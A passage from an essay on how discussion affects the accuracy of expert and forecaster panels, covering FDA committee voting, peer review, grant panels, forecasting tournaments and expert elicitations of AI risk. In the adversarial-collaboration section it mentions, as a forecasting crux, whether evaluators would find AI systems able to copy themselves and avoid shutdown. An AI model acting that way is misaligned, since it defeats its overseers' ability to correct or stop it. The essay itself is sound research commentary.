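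The experiment convinced Estimize to make all first forecasts blind in November 2015. Its average forecast beat Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before the experiment and 64.1% after the switch. Da and Huang compared the same companies in the same quarters of the year and checked that the improvement didn't come from having more forecasts. But this is weaker evidence than the randomized experiment because the whole site switched at once. Without a comparison group, they couldn't rule out that other changes between the two periods contributed to the improvement.

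The site's records also show that users gave the average more weight when it included forecasts by influential users, such as those whose pages other people viewed most. A user's past accuracy had no effect on this measure of influence. When influential users forecast higher earnings than the current average while the company's stock was falling, the final average tended to be less accurate.

Estimize users may know different things, since some work for the companies they forecast or buy those companies' products. This makes Estimize a more favorable setting for blind forecasts than a safety team whose members have all read the same report.

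### Votes on US drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about drugs and medical devices that are hard to judge. A committee typically has around eleven members, who spend a day hearing and discussing evidence before voting on the agency's questions. Until mid-2007, they voted aloud, one after another. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member to vote said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

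Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, at first mostly by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons. They state and explain their votes afterward. The votes are not anonymous, and they are not fully blind because members have already heard each other's opinions for much of the day.

Committees were unanimous much less often after they switched from voting in turn to voting simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analyzed 10,466 individual votes from 1996 to 2014 and found that committees were unanimous on 48% of questions before the switch and 29% after. But members can agree because they followed each other or because the evidence was clear, so the difference alone doesn't show how many people were following.

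To estimate that number, Newham and Midjord built a statistical model in which every member has some private evidence about the drug. Some members vote on that evidence alone, while others also take earlier votes into account. The researchers used the simultaneous votes to measure how often experts agree when they can't see each other's choices, and the order of the yes and no votes under the old rule to estimate how much earlier voters influenced later ones.

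Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Panelists actually did this in only 9% of sequential votes, or about one vote in a committee of eleven. The other willing panelists either already agreed with the earlier voters or had strong enough evidence to resist them. Temporary members were more willing to follow than regular members (55% versus 38%).

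Even one changed vote per question can make a committee look much more certain than it is. When the researchers simulated votes on evenly balanced questions, having members vote in turn raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%.

A member who learned from an earlier vote and one who was afraid to contradict it would leave the same voting record, so the model can't distinguish between them. Under the old rule, members could also give reasons as they voted, so a good argument may have changed some members' minds. Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting makes better use of what members know, but they calculated this from the model and didn't check it against what later happened to the drugs.

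For *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, Urfalino and Costa (2010) read the transcripts of 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the old system. They found that spoken votes were often not plain answers. In a 2005 vote on whether to allow Vioxx back on the market, some members said yes, but only at a lower dose or only for children. In another meeting, a member changed a no to a yes because colleagues had voiced the same reservation. The new procedure separated the vote from the explanation, so a fall in unanimity might partly reflect clearer answers to the agency's exact question.

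Other things changed around the same time. Vioxx's maker had withdrawn the drug in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of being too lenient with the industry. After the 2005 vote, it emerged that ten of the 32 committee members had financial ties to drug companies. The FDA then made it harder for experts with such ties to get permission to take part. Less conflicted or more cautious members could have voted differently under either procedure.

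Urfalino and Costa thought that genuine agreement among experts explained most of the unanimous votes. The FDA rejected secret ballots because it wanted to know what each expert thought. Urfalino and Costa also point out that a unanimous secret ballot reveals how everyone voted. An anonymous poll of a small safety team has the same problem.

Simultaneous voting may also have changed the discussions before the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou, covers 563 committee meetings from 1999 to 2016. Chan and Markou reasoned that members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes have less reason to question them beforehand. After the switch to simultaneous voting, members directed more of their questions to each other (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared the speaking time more equally.

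The discussions also seemed to cover more ground. The researchers used software to represent each word as a point in a 100-dimensional space, with similar words close together, and measured how widely each meeting's words were scattered. The variance grew by about 3% per dimension on average, a modest but statistically significant increase. In their analysis, this broader discussion accounts for just over half of the fall in unanimous votes.

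I'm not sure the causation runs only in that direction. Members who disagree have more to talk about, as the groups choosing a pilot did in the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules or public criticism could have made members disagree more, which could explain both the broader discussions and the split votes. Chan and Markou controlled for members' financial conflicts and got similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change. The similar results in that shorter period make a slow trend a less likely explanation, but there was no control group because every committee changed its procedure at once.

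Unlike Newham and Midjord, Chan and Markou also looked at what happened to drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved. They counted a drug as a possible mistake if it later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, or if the FDA later added or strengthened a boxed warning, its most serious safety warning.

| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted simultaneously |
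|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan calls simultaneous decisions "more than twice as effective," citing the drug withdrawals. But only eleven drugs were withdrawn, and the difference in withdrawals wasn't statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for newer drugs having been on sale for less time. The fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

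The FDA may instead have caused that fall by issuing warnings sooner. It put a boxed warning on 39% of the earlier drugs at approval and on 53% of the later ones. If the agency had become quicker to warn after Vioxx, fewer risky drugs would have been left to receive a first warning later. The committees may have helped it spot those risks, but we can't tell from these figures how much was due to them and how much to the agency's own caution. The figures also leave out good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, although committees recommended slightly more drugs after the change.

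A simultaneous vote at the end can't undo the influence of early speakers. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined split votes on an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even when the panel voted simultaneously. This would be expected if early speakers tend to persuade others, but the pattern doesn't prove it, because the seating may not have been random. Still, it is a reason to collect a first estimate before the discussion as well as a private vote after it.

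### Who speaks first in peer review

Machine-learning conferences already ask for judgments before discussion. Several reviewers each review and score a paper, and the authors reply. The reviewers then read each other's reviews and discuss the paper online, and senior reviewers use the discussion to help decide whether to accept it.

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak in a peer-review discussion sways the result. Working with the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, they chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had received differing scores. They asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion for a random half or so of the papers, and the least favorable reviewer to open it for the rest. They later asked the reviewer at the other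 extreme to join in, so that the same kinds of people would take part either way. Nobody in the discussions knew about the experiment.

The requests worked fairly well. Reviewers who opened the discussion had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 to papers in the first set and 2.76 to papers in the second.

| Result | Favorable reviewer asked to start | Unfavorable reviewer asked to start |
|---|---|---|
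| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |
| Change in average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the standard deviation of scores | −0.23 | −0.21 |

If the first speaker swayed the others, the first set should have had more acceptances. It had slightly fewer, and the difference could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from eight percentage points fewer to one point more. Many reviewers ignored the request to start, which would make any measured effect smaller. Allowing for this roughly doubles the upper limit, so a favorable first speaker probably didn't raise a paper's chance of acceptance by more than two or three points.

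Reviewers influenced each other. The standard deviation of their scores fell by a fifth from about 1.1, while the average hardly changed. Reviewers who spoke first moved toward the others, and the others moved enough in the opposite direction to offset this. This suggests that the first speakers had no more influence than anyone else.

The trial can't show whether the independent reviews explain the lack of herding, because every reviewer wrote one before the discussion. Committing themselves in writing may have made the reviewers hard to sway, like Deutsch and Gerard's students. They could also read all the reviews before anybody spoke, so the first comment may have told them little that was new.

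The trial doesn't rule out deference to senior people, because Stelmakh and colleagues chose the first speakers by their scores, not their status. Earlier laboratory studies found that the first proposal in a discussion predicts a group's decision well, but in some of them the first speakers had volunteered, and volunteers may be more assertive and could win arguments whenever they speak. The trial tested only the effect of speaking first, whereas a head of a safety team who opens every meeting is also senior.

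### Agreement within and between grant panels

Peer review seldom has a right answer to check against, so researchers often measure its reliability instead, meaning whether different reviewers would give the same grant applications similar scores. The usual measure is the correlation between two reviewers' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly across applications and 0 if one reviewer's scores don't help predict the other's. Scores can correlate because both reviewers recognize good applications or because they share a prejudice, so this measure differs from the correlation of errors that makes averaging less useful.

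Agreement among grant reviewers is often low. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that Fogelholm and colleagues found a reliability of about 0.23 for medical research applications. Reliability in other studies it covers ranges from 0.19 to 0.80.

Averaging helps if the reviewers score independently. When two reviewers' scores have correlation r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

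kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23, the average of five reviewers has a reliability of 0.60. If a second set of five reviewers scored the same applications, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.60. It would take 14 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.80.

Discussion can make a panel look far more reliable than this. Suppose five members talk until their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The formula would give a reliability of 0.95, but it no longer applies because the members have adjusted their scores to each other. The only way to find out whether the panel's verdict is reliable is to compare it with another panel's.

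Suppose two panels of three reviewers score the same application from 1 to 6. Before discussion, panel A's scores are 2, 4 and 6, and panel B's are 3, 4 and 5, so both average 4. In panel A, an enthusiast then talks the others into a 5. In panel B, someone raises a doubt about the method and everyone settles on 3. Each panel is now unanimous, but whether the applicant gets the money depends on which panel received the application. A funder that uses only one panel would see its members agree, but not that another panel could have reached a different score.

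Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of patients' medical care. After discussion, the two members of a pair agreed more with each other, but reviewers from different pairs agreed no more than before. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found a similar pattern when several panels scored the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Members of a panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels didn't come to agree with each other.

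According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, earlier studies of grant panels also found that discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. The paper itself examined a European fellowship program in which groups of experts, usually three, already agreed closely before they met. So low agreement isn't inevitable, but discussion has little chance to improve anything when experts already agree.

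Reviewers tend to like panel discussions. Those surveyed in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) thought the meetings helped to clarify differences of opinion and to inform panel members who hadn't been assigned the application. This is useful, but if those members also vote, their scores may depend heavily on what two or three colleagues have just told them. A panel of fifteen could then provide only a few independent judgments of the application.

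A funder could cancel out some of the differences between panels by giving each application to two small panels that don't talk to each other and averaging their scores, much as Navajas and colleagues averaged their separate groups in Buenos Aires. If that is too expensive, it could do this for a random sample of applications to learn how much its decisions depend on who is on the panel. This wouldn't show whether the panels were right, because two panels can agree and share the same poor judgment about research.

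## Forecasting tournaments on world events and AI risk

Grant panels rarely find out whether they were right, but forecasters do if their questions have a deadline. Researchers can therefore have people forecast under different rules and compare their accuracy. They have also run tournaments on AI risk, although the most important questions in those won't have answers until 2100.

### Alone, with the crowd's numbers or in a team

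The IARPA tournament that provided the large set of IDEA data was a contest among five university research groups. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, used it to test how much forecasters should interact. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to different conditions, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). Some worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. The rest joined online teams of up to 25, where they could share news articles, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's. All of them estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012, and could update their estimates until a question closed.

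The table shows average Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. The project also randomly varied how much forecasting training people received, and the figures are averages over the three kinds of training.

| First-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
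| Worked alone but saw the crowd's forecasts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Worked in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Seeing the crowd's forecasts improved accuracy a little, and joining a team improved it more. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that teams had an advantage of about 10%, which matches the first week's results, but by the last week their scores were 27% better than those of people working alone. Teams also outperformed individuals in the second year.

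Mellers and colleagues concluded that the results strongly contradict theorists who favor independence. That goes a bit too far, because these scores measure the accuracy of individuals. The usual argument for independence is that it improves a group's average, and individual scores can't show whether 25 people working alone would have had a less accurate average than a team of 25. Pilgrim and Becker proved that individuals get more accurate when their opinions converge, even if the average doesn't change.

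A later analysis, *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), helps with this problem by examining what kind of error the teams reduced. It illustrates bias, information and noise with someone who predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both come up heads. If she knows nothing about the results, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss and says 0% or 50% accordingly, her forecasts vary because she has information. If she mistakenly relies on a toss from some other game, they vary just as much, but the variation is noise. If she thinks the coin lands on heads 60% of the time, she has a bias, and her forecasts will be too high on average.

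Satopää and colleagues took data from all four years of the tournament and fitted a statistical model to the forecasts people made 30 days before the answer was known. The next table shows how much each kind of improvement lowered the Brier score when people worked in teams instead of alone.

| Improvement from teamwork | People without probability training | People with probability training |
|---|---|---|
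| Less noise | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Less bias | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| More information | 2.0% | 3.8% |

Reducing noise made the biggest difference, but an organizer might get that benefit without letting anyone talk. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a follow-up by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Teams also reduced bias and made better use of the available facts, and these gains are harder to get from a simple average. Most groups of forecasters overestimated the chance of change, and averaging their answers would have preserved this shared bias. Together, the reduced bias and better use of facts lowered the score by about 6% for untrained people and 10% for trained ones. These two improvements are the best evidence so far that sharing reasons can be worth some loss of independence.

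The trade-off still depends on how similar teammates' errors became. Encouragingly, Hanea and colleagues found no increase in that similarity within the IDEA groups.

The project also gave teams training that an ordinary committee doesn't get. It taught them how to give constructive criticism, warned them about groupthink and told them to take uncomfortable arguments seriously. Satopää and colleagues think this may explain why teamwork reduced bias. They also suggest that people on teams made fewer erratic forecasts because a wildly wrong one could lower their status. Concern for reputation may have made these forecasters more careful, although it can also lead people to hide what they know, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's models.

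Teams didn't always do better than individuals. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone in the last four months of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single surprise is weak evidence about teams in general, but the teams' extra confidence made their score worse on this question.

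After the first year, the project put 60 of its most accurate forecasters into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. In the last week of a question they scored 0.07 on average, compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. They were chosen for their accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working together. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that these teams spread their discussions more evenly among members than other teams did. Accuracy on a question also rose with the share of members who took part, up to about 50–60%, so a panel organizer may not need everybody to comment on every question.

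### Metaculus and its hidden period

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, people forecast individually but can see a "community prediction," the median of users' forecasts with recent ones counting for more. The site hides this number at first, so the first people to answer a new question can't copy it. The length of this hidden period varies by question. When Metaculus announced its Quarterly Cup, a contest on current events, it promised an extended hidden period on many questions to help identify exceptional forecasters.

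Hiding the crowd forecast at first helps keep scoring fair, since anyone who copies a good crowd forecast will look like a good forecaster. It also gives the site a set of blind estimates, but the median favors recent forecasts, so it soon depends mostly on people who could see it when they answered. Someone who wants the independent version would have to save the forecasts as they stood at the end of the hidden period.

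### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on one of these risks or on long-run risks in general. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But in the tournament's full report, the numbers of experts in each field, including 32 in AI, add up to 80, so there were probably 89 superforecasters.

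The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast on their own, then worked in teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other only later. The organizers gave prizes for good written explanations so that participants would share their best arguments instead of withholding them to win. They couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-run questions, so they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

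In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion didn't move AI experts and superforecasters much toward each other's views. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

Participants made their first forecasts privately, but the forecasts weren't fully independent. The organizers gave everyone background material on human extinction from AI that included seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The experts also had social ties. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

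Another problem is that about half of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of those who signed up.

The numbers also need to be read with caution. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but the eightfold gap between their estimates is far smaller than the shift in the public's.

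### A second attempt with 22 people

Participants in the tournament had to divide their time among dozens of questions, and some complained that they were tired by the time the two sides met. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller project, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

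The institute recruited eleven people skeptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote to each other and met on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

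At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap shrank almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell, but many participants said the arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts. With eleven people on each side, the median could also shift noticeably if one or two of them changed their minds.

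The project was more successful at showing what the two sides disagreed about. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low well-being.

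The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed much more about timing. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the skeptics. The skeptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, as it usually has, and thought that killing every human would be difficult even for advanced AI. The concerned group thought AI systems were more likely to develop dangerous goals and had less faith in society's response. They pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as it was to many large mammals when humans spread across the continents.

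The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The skeptics mostly distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one.

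Even so, the institute calculated that one of the top cruxes could be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Such small numbers make sense because if two people knew of a single question that would probably settle their dispute, they would already have taken its likely answer into account and would disagree less.

### Why neither side persuaded the other

People's estimates usually move closer together when they see each other's, so it is surprising that months of argument did so little to narrow the gap here. This may be because the participants judged for themselves. Nobody could fire them for disagreeing, and the organizers didn't ask for a consensus. The procedures apparently protected them from being talked into an agreement they didn't believe in.

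But forecasters who resist the other side can still defer to their own. When the 22 participants ranked possible cruxes, whether their peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups. Their forecasts therefore seem to have been based partly on what people they trusted believed. If so, a panel like this is closer to two clusters of opinion than to 22 separate judgments.

A less flattering explanation is that people were defending views they already held. Karger and colleagues favor a version of this for the 2022 tournament, arguing that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. Writing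 down a forecast at the start may have made people on both sides more reluctant to change it, as in the experiments on first choices.

Stubbornness is a weaker explanation for the continued disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. Both groups could accurately summarize the other side's arguments, and most participants had spent dozens of hours on them. They seem to have understood the arguments and found them unconvincing.

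Perhaps the evidence can't settle these questions yet. That would explain why the cruxes were weak and why people who agreed about much else still differed by a factor of more than a hundred on the risk by 2100. It would also explain the contrast with the Good Judgment teams, whose questions stayed open for about three months on average while new facts kept arriving that one person might see before another. Satopää and colleagues found that teamwork improved people's information most in the last weeks before a question was resolved. Forecasters arguing about 2100 mostly have the same facts but disagree about what they mean.

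The last two explanations are compatible and together probably account for most of what happened. Without decisive evidence, people need some starting assumption about how the world works, and nothing forces them to give it up. The independence explanation is weaker, given the participants' ties and the weight they gave to their peers.

The lack of convergence was not necessarily a failure, because if one side is nearly right, moving halfway would have made it less accurate. But it leaves a committee without a usable group estimate. The plain average of the final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%, whereas their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. The choice of formula affects the group estimate more than eight weeks of discussion did, so reporting both medians is more honest.

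### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that resolved first. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

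| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four events were unrelated, multiplying their ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes reflect AI models improving faster than people expected, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one piece of evidence that favors the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1.

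The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts did so by more. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts may tend to be optimistic about progress in their own field, which would have helped them with AI and hurt them with hydrogen.

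The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, a much bigger difference than any between the groups. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend, and even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well.

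A committee can't use these results to decide whose estimate of extinction to trust, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the rest. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030. Researchers could also use those questions to help assess whether the months of discussion were useful, by comparing each person's private first forecast with their last one.

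### The expert panel since 2025

The institute's current project replaces debate with regular surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company employees. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, the organizers send everyone five or six questions and ask for forecasts with written reasons. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy and for the best explanations.

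Experts and superforecasters mostly agree on these questions. The experts expect slightly more progress, but the gap is much smaller than the one over extinction. This fits the idea that the earlier disputes were hard to resolve because of their subject. The new panel asks mainly about measurable things between now and 2040, such as electricity use and private investment. But it also has a different mix of experts, so the subject may not be the only reason for the closer agreement.

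Before answering, panelists see how the organizers will decide each question, along with relevant historical figures. Precise definitions help prevent misreadings like those in the reef study. The historical figures are also useful, but they give everyone the same anchor. When the organizers asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, they showed a figure of 2% for the recent past. A newer version of the source paper gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18% by 2030. If the 2% figure pulled forecasts down, it did so for the whole panel.

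Critics raised a similar concern about a question with three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. One argued in a comment under *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the baseline scenario already assumed more progress than the panelists might have predicted unprompted. The organizers also caused confusion by first reporting the answers as the probability of each scenario, when they had asked people to predict what panelists would say in 2030. According to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected the wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say that the "rapid" scenario was the closest match. This forecast is neither the expert's own impression of AI progress nor a view that defers to others. Someone could be fairly sure that progress will be rapid and still doubt that the other panelists will describe it that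 way.

The institute published the results of the first three rounds in November 2025, so panelists have since been able to look up what their colleagues predicted. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that the eighth round, in 2026, repeated one of the original questions for the first time. The question was how AI would affect society by 2040. Any change in the answers could reflect a year of news about AI, the influence of the published medians, or both. The organizers could begin to separate these effects by asking panelists whether they had read the earlier results, or by asking the same question of new recruits who hadn't.

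## Expert panels on AI risk, human and simulated

Forecasting panels mostly ask about things that somebody will eventually measure. People who assess AI risk also need numbers that nobody can check later, such as the chance that criminals using a particular AI model would succeed in writing malware. Since 2025, several teams have estimated such numbers with structured panels of human experts or of AI models in their place. Some of these teams published enough detail to show how much the panel members influenced one another.

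### Two groups in one workshop

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, held for cybersecurity experts. The experts considered a scenario in which criminals had tricked their way into a large company's systems and wanted to install malware. They looked at five hacking puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks for testing AI models. For each puzzle, they estimated how likely the criminals were to succeed if that puzzle was the hardest one the criminals' AI model could solve.

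The workshop followed the IDEA protocol. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and write down an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates. They worked in two separate groups, and the organizers split up people from the same organization.

Eleven of the 20 invited experts accepted, but two couldn't attend and two left after the first hour. The organizers later excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. That left five people with usable answers to all five puzzles, three in group A and two in group B. The table shows their average estimates before and after each discussion, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

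| Fastest human team's time on the puzzle | Group A | Group B | Gap between the groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7% → 28.0% | 25.3% → 25.5% | 5.4 → 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 44.0% → 41.7% | 28.5% → 27.5% | 15.5 → 14.2 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% → 39.0% | 30.0% → 30.0% | 10.0 → 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% → 58.3% | 33.5% → 33.0% | 18.2 → 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% → 71.7% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 32.5 → 33.7 |

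On the fourth puzzle, group A's figures went from 55, 40 and 60% to 60, 55 and 60%, and group B's went from 35 and 32% to 33 and 33%. The figures within each group moved closer together while the two groups moved further apart, as happened with the discussion groups in Buenos Aires. Most of the shift came from one person, who went from 40% to 55% after hearing from two colleagues with higher figures.

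SaferAI would have estimated 72% for the hardest puzzle if it had run only group A and 38% if it had run only group B, and either estimate would have looked like a consensus.

Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the arguments that prevailed in each group. Group A thought that many criminals have limited skills, so an AI model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than an isolated puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

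The discussions may not have created the gap. On the first three puzzles, the groups moved slightly closer together while they talked. Over all five puzzles, the discussions widened the gap by only about 3 points. The other 31 points were there from the start or appeared when the experts moved on to a new puzzle and wrote down a private estimate.

But those private estimates weren't independent either, because after the first puzzle everyone had already heard their own group's arguments. Explaining a first estimate for the last puzzle, one member of group B said the earlier discussion had persuaded them to focus on whether the puzzle resembled a real network. Only the first estimates for the first puzzle came before any discussion of the puzzles, and group A was already 5 points higher then. Perhaps its members were more impressed by AI, and this showed more on harder puzzles. With three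 people in one group and two in the other, there is too little data to tell. SaferAI could have learned more by having everyone answer all five questions privately before the first discussion.

The organizers also told everyone that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. Group B's averages never rose above 30% on the first three puzzles. If the 25% was badly wrong, it probably skewed both groups' estimates in the same direction, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal the mistake. Some participants felt pressure to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

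The discussions had some value. One person who later left early first gave 75% for the easiest puzzle and then changed it to 30%, apparently because colleagues cleared up a misunderstanding. The two excluded experts are harder to account for because they took part in the discussions and may have influenced the estimates in the published table, even though their own don't seem to be in it.

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time raised the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve Cybench's hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups disagreed.

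### A Delphi with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a much larger panel for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025.

The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic," meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no additional precautions, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% if companies and governments took "pragmatic" precautions.

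These figures are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so a minority with very high estimates could account for much of the 21.5%. Medians would have helped readers judge whether this happened.

After giving their first answers, the experts saw histograms of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments and AI-generated summaries of them, and could then revise their answers. It isn't entirely clear how often they received this feedback. The description of the method implies that they got it in both the second and third rounds, but the published examples are labeled "Rounds 2 and 3" for questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and only "Round 3" for questions about its severity. If the labels are right, the experts had only one chance to reconsider the catastrophe estimates after seeing other people's.

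To save people time, the organizers also filled in the later forms with each person's earlier answers, so skipping a question counted as confirming the earlier answer. Hemming and colleagues' reef study had used blank forms. Pre-filling probably keeps later answers closer to the blind ones, but it makes it hard to tell whether people considered the feedback and rejected it or never looked at it.

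Saeri and colleagues don't report how the answers changed between rounds, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed from the beginning, persuaded each other or drifted toward the middle of the group's answers. They say the Delphi method separates stable consensus from premature convergence, but nobody can check this without the results of each round. The team has made its data public, so other researchers may be able to compare the rounds. A fair comparison would count only the 214 people who completed all three.

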